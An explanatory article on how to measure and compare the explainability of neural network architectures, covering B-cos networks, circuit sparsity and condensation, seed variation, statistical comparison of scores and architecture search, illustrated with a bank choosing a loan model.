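With *B* = 1, a B-cos neuron computes an ordinary weighted sum. With *B* = 2 and weights (0.6, 0.8), the input (3, 4) has a length of 5 and a cosine of 1 with the weights, so the output is 5. The input (5, 0) has the same length but a cosine of 0.6, so an ordinary neuron would output 3, while the B-cos neuron outputs 5 × 0.36 = 1.8. Because a B-cos neuron can respond strongly only to inputs that resemble its weights, training pushes the weights towards patterns that matter for the task.

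For a given input, a B-cos neuron multiplies each input value by a fixed number, the value's weight times |cos|^(*B*−1). The multiplications in successive layers combine into one, so the output for a class is a weighted sum of the pixels. Each pixel's share of the sum is its attribution. For the input (3, 4), the shares are 1.8 and 3.2, which add up to the output of 5.

A ReLU network also reduces to a weighted sum for each input, but the weights usually mean little to a person. The network also adds constants that can't be attributed to any pixel. B-cos networks have no such constants inside them, so the map of pixel contributions accounts for the whole output.

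B-cos networks lose little accuracy. The 2022 versions of VGG-11, ResNet-34, InceptionNet and DenseNet-121 classified ImageNet photographs about as well as the originals. Böhle, Singh and colleagues extended the design to ConvNeXt and vision transformers in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023), and their best models were over 80% accurate. The built-in explanation maps scored higher than other explanation methods on every architecture they tested. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes converting a trained language model and training it further, and *B-cos GNNs* (2026) adapts the design to networks that process graphs.

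An exact map still doesn't predict how the output changes when an input changes, because the multipliers depend on the input. In the example, the second value contributes 3.2 of the output of 5. Removing it changes the input to (3, 0), which lowers the cosine to 0.6 and the output to 1.08, a fall of 3.92 rather than 3.2. A map that describes the calculation perfectly could therefore score poorly on a removal test.

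The built-in map also complicates comparisons between architectures, because only B-cos networks have one. If a B-cos ResNet with its own map outscores an ordinary ResNet with Grad-CAM, the difference could come from the network, the explanation method, or both.

### Does explainability have to cost anything?

Some researchers deny that there is a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, report that both interpretability and capability improved as they increased training computation a thousandfold. Their company, Guide Labs, built Steerling-8B, a language model that can attribute its output to words in the prompt, human-understandable concepts and training data. It is competitive with open models that needed 2 to 16 times as much computation to train. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026)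 presents language models that match ordinary ones and calls the trade-off an artefact of model design.

These results don't contradict the heavy penalties that Gao and colleagues found, because the groups measured different things. Attributing an answer to a concept is a weaker requirement than having a circuit of nine edges that a person can check by hand. B-cos networks have a small penalty for a similar reason. They show which pixels contributed to a decision, but don't require anyone to understand what the neurons in between do.

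### Training towards the score

A network designed to score well on a measure of explainability may do so without becoming easier to understand, as happened with the text models altered to raise their comprehensiveness scores. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) lists the "proxy fidelity problem" among the field's open problems. Two 2026 studies tested for this problem in circuits.

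Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, removed weights from vision transformers that were already trained, which takes far less computation than training a sparse network from the start. Removing 70% and 90% of the weights left the circuit for recognising a class with about 3 and 9 times fewer weights than in the original network. But the circuits did not have fewer nodes, taking up 15.0% of all nodes in the original and between 15.6% and 15.9% in the pruned versions. The circuits had lost weights only because the whole network had, and a person would have just as many nodes to understand.

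The circuits in the sparse models by Gao and colleagues had few nodes as well as few edges, so they avoid this problem. Zhang suspects that a network trained with few weights organises its computation around them, while pruning after training only removes parts of a computation that already exists.

Pruning also improved the deletion scores of the networks' heat maps, because pruned networks lost confidence quickly whichever pixels Zhang deleted. The maps' advantage over a random order of deletion fell from 0.18 in the original network to 0.01 after 90% of the weights were pruned. As a control, Zhang trained a network further without pruning it. This changed most of the scores for neurons and heat maps at least as much as pruning 70% of the weights did, so without the control, the effect of extra training would have looked like an effect of sparsity.

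Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, trained language models directly towards smaller circuits. The procedure repeats four steps:

1. Rank the connections between the model's attention heads and layers by their importance for one task.
2. Cut the least important 30%.
3. Train a small add-on to the model until the remaining connections reproduce the original model's outputs.
4. Keep the cut only if accuracy on the task falls by no more than five percentage points and the model's general ability to predict text, measured by perplexity, worsens by no more than 5%. Otherwise undo the cut and try a smaller one.

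Senthil Kumar tried this on four tasks with eight models of up to 4 billion weights. In 30 of the 32 combinations, the circuits were smaller than those the best existing search found in the unmodified model, by a factor of 8.1 on average. The same procedure without the training step gave circuits 7.4 times larger, so most of the reduction came from changing the model.

A smaller circuit helps explain the original model only if the two still work alike. The condensed circuit gave the same answer as the original on a median of 96.5% of test cases. It also predicted the original's mistakes better than an equally small circuit from the unmodified model, scoring 0.894 against 0.645 on a scale where guessing gets 0.5. Nearly all its connections were already among those that mattered in the original, which is good evidence that the computation had not just moved elsewhere.

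There are signs that it changed, though. On one task, the model completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". Earlier researchers had identified the attention heads GPT-2 uses for this task, including eight backups that mostly take over when the main ones fail. The condensed circuit left out three of the backups. Senthil Kumar also altered the signal that, according to the published explanation, steers the model away from the repeated name. The answer flipped as predicted in 93% of cases for the condensed circuit but in only 64.5% for the unmodified model. The condensed circuit therefore follows the published explanation more closely than the unmodified model does, even though it is supposed to explain that model.

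The count of connections also ignores computation inside each remaining head or layer and inside the add-on, so some of the complexity could have moved there without affecting the score. The training shrank circuits only for the task it targeted, not for the other three. Perplexity rose by a median of 9% on text that the procedure had not used as a check, more than the 5% it allowed on the text it did use.

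## How should one choose between architectures by such a measure?

Suppose the bank has narrowed its choice to two architectures, A and B, and wants an explainability score to help it decide. The published rankings conflict, so the bank has to train and score its own networks. The result will depend on how it handles accuracy, seeds and explanation methods, so it should settle these choices before computing any scores.

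### Decide who needs the explanation

*"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (2022) argues that no single metric suits every kind of explanation, and that the choice should depend on the audience and what they will use the explanation for. The bank might have three audiences:

| Who needs the explanation | What they want to know | A suitable score |
|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | Which facts led to the refusal | Height of a tree that matches the network's refusals |
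| Loan officer | What the network will decide on the next case | How well officers predict its decisions |
| Engineer | Which part of the network caused an error | Size of the circuit behind the decision |

A can be better for the applicant and B for the engineer, so the bank has to decide whose needs come first.

It should also write down the whole procedure in advance, because anyone who tries enough combinations can find one that favours the answer they wanted. In *X-Hacking*, Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) showed how easy this is with explanations of single models. They trained a standard model on each of 23 datasets and noted its most important feature. Then they let an automatic search try other models for an hour and looked only at those more accurate than the standard model. None of these pushed the feature out of the top three on about a third of the datasets, but almost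 all of them did on roughly another third. A bank could use such a search to find an accurate model that seems to ignore an applicant's age. Someone who prefers architecture B could likewise keep changing the explanation method and the metric until B came out ahead.

### Match the accuracy or plot it

Explainability scores often change with accuracy, so a difference between two architectures' scores may come from accuracy instead of design. *Impact of Accuracy on Model Interpretations* (2020) recommends different explanation methods for different levels of accuracy. The simplest remedy is to compare only trained models whose accuracy is within a narrow range, such as one percentage point. This takes extra training runs. For example, *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024) describes fine-tuning a French language model with 200 seeds to get 100 models of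 equivalent accuracy.

If one architecture is simply more accurate, the bank would have to handicap it to match the other, and would then be scoring a network it does not intend to use. It is better to plot accuracy against explainability. Take three other architectures:

| Architecture | Accuracy | Explainability |
|---|---|---|
| C | 90% | 0.50 |
| D | 88% | 0.60 |
| E | 70% | 0.55 |

E is worse than D on both counts, so the bank can drop it. C and D remain and form the Pareto front, meaning that no option beats either of them on both counts. The bank then has to judge whether an extra 0.10 in explainability is worth 20 more wrong decisions per 1,000 applicants.

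Some researchers combine the two numbers instead. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) rescales each measure so that the worst model in the comparison gets 0 and the best gets 1, and then computes

combined score = α × (rescaled F1 score) + (1 − α) × (rescaled explainability)

A higher α gives more weight to the F1 score. Choosing α makes the priority explicit, but the rescaling depends on which models are compared, so adding one model can reverse the order of two others. If the bank uses accuracy in place of F1 and sets α to 0.75, C beats D by 0.75 to 0.25 when they are the only candidates. Adding E, which nobody would choose, raises D's rescaled accuracy from 0 to 0.9, and D then beats C by 0.925 to 0.75.

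### Train several seeds

Black and colleagues found that networks trained on the same loan records from different seeds can give different reasons for the same decision. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023) later isolated the effect of starting weights in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*. They trained 100 small networks on each of three tables of data and 20 on news articles, giving every network for a dataset the same data in the same order. They kept the networks whose accuracy was within five points of the best. These gave almost identical probabilities, but in most cases their attributions differed widely. The Rashomon effect is the existence of many equally good models that solve a task in different ways.

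In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) separated three sources of randomness: the starting weights, the order of the training data, and dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. They trained 100 networks for each source while holding the other two fixed, and 100 more with all three varying. On tables of data, the starting weights usually caused the most disagreement, about as much as all three sources together. A researcher who kept the starting weights fixed and only reshuffled the data would underestimate the variation. On images, the three sources differed less. Fine-tuning has a similar limitation. Every run starts from the same pretrained weights, so comparing runs doesn't reveal what a new round of pretraining would change.

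Apicella and colleagues used a fully connected network for the tables and a ResNet for the images, so they can't tell whether the difference comes from the architecture or the data. They say a controlled comparison of architectures on the same datasets is still needed. There is some evidence that the variation depends on the kind of model. In *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025), an ensemble of decision trees gave much the same explanation for every seed, while a deep network trained on the same data gave attributions that reversed direction between seeds. The reversal appeared when SHAP explained the network's raw score, but not when LIME explained its probability. Researchers comparing architectures should therefore explain the same kind of output for each.

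Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, turned this variation into a score. They trained a simple classifier to tell which of two training runs had produced an attribution map. If it is right in a share *M* of cases,

consistency = 1 − 2 × |*M* − 0.5|

averaged over pairs of runs. If the classifier can only guess, *M* is 0.5 and the consistency is 1. For two runs of a small convolutional network, it was right 97.3% of the time, which gives 0.05. On handwritten digits, support vector machines scored 0.94, a fully connected network 0.07 and ResNet18 0.

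These figures exaggerate the contrast, because a classifier can separate two sets of maps by a small but regular difference. A consistency of 0 doesn't mean the maps have nothing in common. The support vector machines were also less accurate, at 94% against over 99% for ResNet18. Still, a bank that retrains its network every year may want to report consistency alongside its main score, since Müller and colleagues warn that users may lose trust if the explanations change after an update.

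The explanation method can add randomness of its own. According to *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026), SHAP can give different attributions for the same model and input, because common versions estimate attributions from random samples. This randomness seems to matter less than the training seed. In *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), importance scores varied far more across five trainings of a recurrent network than across five repeats of the explanation. The bank should average the repeated explanations for each trained model and use most of its compute for new training runs, because repeated explanations of one network still count as one seed.

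### Five seeds of each architecture

The bank trains A and B with five seeds each, to about the same accuracy, and scores them with explanation method 1:

| Architecture | Scores of the five seeds | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62, 0.66, 0.58, 0.64, 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.032 |
| B | 0.70, 0.55, 0.73, 0.60, 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.074 |

B leads by 0.03. The standard error of the difference, which measures how far chance alone would typically move it, is

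√(0.032²/5 + 0.074²/5) ≈ 0.036

B's lead is smaller than its standard error, so the experiment does not establish that B is better by this measure. With so few seeds, a 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.06 to 0.12. If the bank had trained each architecture only once, it could have seen any of 25 pairs of scores. B is ahead in 16 of these, A is ahead in 8, and they tie in 1.

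More seeds would help, but if the true lead is 0.03 and the scores keep varying this much, the bank would need about 29 seeds of each architecture to bring the standard error down to half the lead. It may be more sensible to conclude that the two are about equally explainable under method 1 and choose on another ground, such as cost.

B's scores also vary more than A's, and the bank will use one trained model rather than an average. It could train several networks of type B and keep the one that scored 0.73. Part of that high score may be luck in the choice of test cases, so the bank should score the network again on new cases. If it still gets about 0.73, it is a better choice than any of the A networks, at least under method 1.

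Confidence intervals can also show how uncertain a single model's score is. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports 95% intervals for how much language models' explanations of their own answers help to predict those answers. On a set of moral dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B scored −30%, with an interval from −45% to −17%, so its explanations made the predictions worse. For two small Qwen models, each on a different dataset, the interval included zero. Resampling only the test cases leaves out the variation between seeds, so a comparison of architectures has to resample the seeds too.

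### One shared method, the average or the best?

The bank then repeats the comparison with explanation method 2, and A leads by 0.71 to 0.60. If the seeds vary as much as they did under method 1, this lead is about three standard errors, which is much stronger evidence. The bank can now compare the architectures in four ways:

| Comparison | A | B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 for both | 0.62 | 0.65 | B, not established |
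| Method 2 for both | 0.71 | 0.60 | A |
| Average of the two methods | 0.665 | 0.625 | A |
| Best method for each | 0.71 | 0.65 | A |

Using the same method for both architectures gives their explanations the same form. *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2016) gives this as a reason to use methods such as LIME, which work on any model. It is hard to compare what people learn from two models if one is explained with rules and the other with a tree. But a shared method can suit one architecture poorly, as Grad-CAM did with EfficientViT. The bank should use a single method for both if its software or its regulator requires that method.

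An average over methods is less useful, because an applicant receives one explanation, not a mixture. It also lowers an architecture's score when a method fails on it, even though nobody would use that method there.

Comparing architectures using the best method for each is usually fairest, because it is closest to what the bank would do in practice. However, trying more methods raises the best score by luck. Suppose every method has a true score of 0.60 and measurement errors with a standard deviation of 0.03. The best of two methods will then average about 0.62, and the best of ten about 0.65. The bank should therefore try the same number of methods on each architecture, choose the best on one set of cases, and report its score on another. In the example, this puts A ahead by 0.06, but B's scores varied so much between seeds that the bank should check the lead with more seeds.

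Practitioners have no agreed rule for such cases. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) tested six explanation methods on several kinds of model and found that the methods often disagreed. It also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and found no principled way that they resolved the conflicts.

Several details of the measurement can favour one method or one architecture:

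- Some metrics work almost the same way as the method they score. Klein and colleagues give the example of a method that hides patches of an image and a removal test that hides patches of the same size. Such a method has an unfair advantage when the bank picks the best one.
- Methods that rely on sampling need enough samples for each trained model. Müller and colleagues found that some networks needed up to twelve times as many as others before their explanations settled, and that the default settings of a popular software package were too low for many.
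- For removal tests, *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (2023) recommends trying several replacements for the missing pixels. The bank should also normalise the scores.
- For scores meant to reflect what a network has learned, the bank should also score untrained networks. If untrained versions of A average 0.30 and those of B average 0.50, training has added 0.32 to A's score under method 1 but only 0.15 to B's.

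### Check the result with people

An automated score can narrow a long list to two or three architectures, and the bank can then test how well people predict those networks' decisions. Testing five networks each of A and B, with 30 people who see explanations and 30 who don't for every network, would take 600 people. That would cost about $1,000 at the price Colin and colleagues estimated for lay participants. Loan officers would cost more, but the result would be more relevant to the bank. If the participants predict B's decisions better even though A has the higher score, the bank should go by the participants' results, because the score was only a substitute for testing people.

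A language model can replace the participants in an early round, but the bank should try at least two models. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020), the ranking of explanations mostly stayed the same across three seeds but could change when a different language model made the predictions.

### Can one score cover different kinds of model?

To decide whether it needs a neural network at all, the bank may also want to compare A and B with a decision tree or a linear model. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, doubt that anyone can objectively compare interpretability across such different models. They tested 16 methods for building interpretable models on 216 datasets and compared the accuracy of all the methods. But they compared interpretability only within a family, by counting the nodes of trees and the non-zero coefficients of linear models.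 They did so because these counts have no common unit, since a reader has to do different kinds of work to understand a tree with twelve nodes and a formula with twelve coefficients.

Jo, Aghaei and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees*, propose a common unit. Decision complexity is the smallest number of parameters a model needs to make a prediction on a new case. They count it differently for each kind of model, which gives these figures for a loan application with 20 inputs:

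| Model | What Jo and colleagues count | Decision complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Full decision tree of height 3 | Nodes, including leaves | 15 |
| Logistic regression | Features, plus a constant | 21 |
| Network with two hidden layers of 16 neurons | Connections | 592 |
| Forest of 100 such trees | Nodes in all the trees | 1,500 |
| Comparison with 10,000 past applicants | Past applicants | 10,000 |

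The order is plausible at the two ends but doubtful in the middle. The count gives a yes-or-no question about income the same weight as one multiplication inside a network, although Slack and colleagues found that people handled trees and networks very differently. It also includes every node of the tree, even though a single decision uses only three questions and a leaf. Like Slack and colleagues' operation count, it gives an architecture the same score for every random seed.

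The objection from Billa and colleagues is strong against counting parts, and it also affects comparisons between networks. An edge in a transformer's circuit and an edge in a convolutional network's circuit do different calculations, so 40 of one may be harder to follow than 40 of the other. The objection is weaker against scores that measure what people can do with a model. The share of decisions that loan officers predict correctly means the same thing for a tree, a linear model and a transformer. So does the share of refusals that a tree of height 3 reproduces, provided the inputs have names.

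For this reason, the bank should include a simple model in its accuracy plot. In experiments by Jo and colleagues, which limited how unequally the models could treat different groups, the best complex models were on average 4.2 percentage points more accurate than the decision trees. A gap of that size would mean 42 more wrong decisions per 1,000 applicants, which some lenders might accept in return for a model whose decisions people can follow without a separate explanation.

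### Searching for an architecture

Choosing from a list limits the bank to designs that somebody has already built, mostly for accuracy. A computer can search for new ones instead. Carmichael, Moon and Jacobs (2021), in *Learning Interpretable Models Through Multi-Objective NAS*, searched for image networks that were both accurate and explainable. NAS stands for neural architecture search. Their networks repeat a small block with six connections, each of which can be one of five operations, such as a convolution, an average over neighbouring positions (called pooling) or nothing. That gives 5⁶ = 15,625 possible designs. The search works like breeding:

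1. Start with 64 random designs, train each of them, and measure its accuracy and explainability.
2. Prefer the designs on the Pareto front, which no other design beats on both counts.
3. Combine and randomly change these to produce new designs.
4. Train and score the new designs, and repeat.

Their measure of explainability, introspectability, depends on how differently the network responds to different classes. They average the activity of all the layers over the images of each class *c*, which gives a list of numbers *m*_c, and compute

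introspectability = average of [1 − cos(*m*_c, *m*_k)] over all pairs of classes *c* and *k*

If the average activity is (3, 1) for cats and (1, 3) for dogs, the cosine is 0.6 and the introspectability is 0.4. If the network responds identically to both, the introspectability is 0.

Carmichael and colleagues compared this search with one that aimed only for accuracy:

| Images | Search aims for | Highest accuracy | Median accuracy | Highest introspectability |
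|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Accuracy | 99.1% | 98.8% | 0.353 |
| | Both | 99.1% | 98.6% | 0.390 |
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 87.7% | 84.3% | 0.328 |
| | Both | 87.9% | 74.6% | 0.552 |
| Small ImageNet pictures | Accuracy | 47.8% | 44.9% | 0.301 |
| | Both | 47.3% | 39.1% | 0.317 |

The joint search found networks about as accurate as the best from the other search, and on CIFAR-10 it also found much more introspectable ones. The gain in introspectability was small on the other two datasets. The most accurate networks and the most introspectable ones were generally different designs, so the bank would still have to choose between them.

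A search gives the bank a wider range of compromises than a list does. It also shows which parts of the design matter. In these experiments, networks with more convolutions tended to be more accurate, while those with more pooling were more introspectable. The search on CIFAR-10 took six days on one graphics processor. Larger networks would need far more time, and repeating every design with five seeds would multiply the computing time by five. Searching with one seed and retraining only the finalists with new seeds would take less time. The finalists need retraining because the best score among many designs is partly luck.

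The main risk is that a search will select architectures that score well because of a weakness in the measure. Carmichael and colleagues found some designs with high introspectability that classified images no better than chance, and they point out that adding layers with no effect on the output could raise the score. They offer some evidence that the score is useful. When they deliberately mislabelled a fifth of the CIFAR-10 data, the wrong labels were easier to detect from the activity of highly introspectable networks. But they did not test whether people could predict or explain these networks' decisions any better, and a network can keep its classes well apart internally while still deciding by a rule that nobody can follow.

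For tables of data such as loan records, Schneider (2023), in *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models*, describes a search tied more directly to what people can follow. It chooses which features a model may use, which of them may interact, and which may push the prediction in only one direction, so that, for example, a higher income could never raise the estimated risk. One run produces a range of models, which matched or beat leading methods on both performance and interpretability in benchmark tests. A loan officer can check these restrictions without an explanation method, so the bank would not have to decide whether to trust method 1 or method 2.
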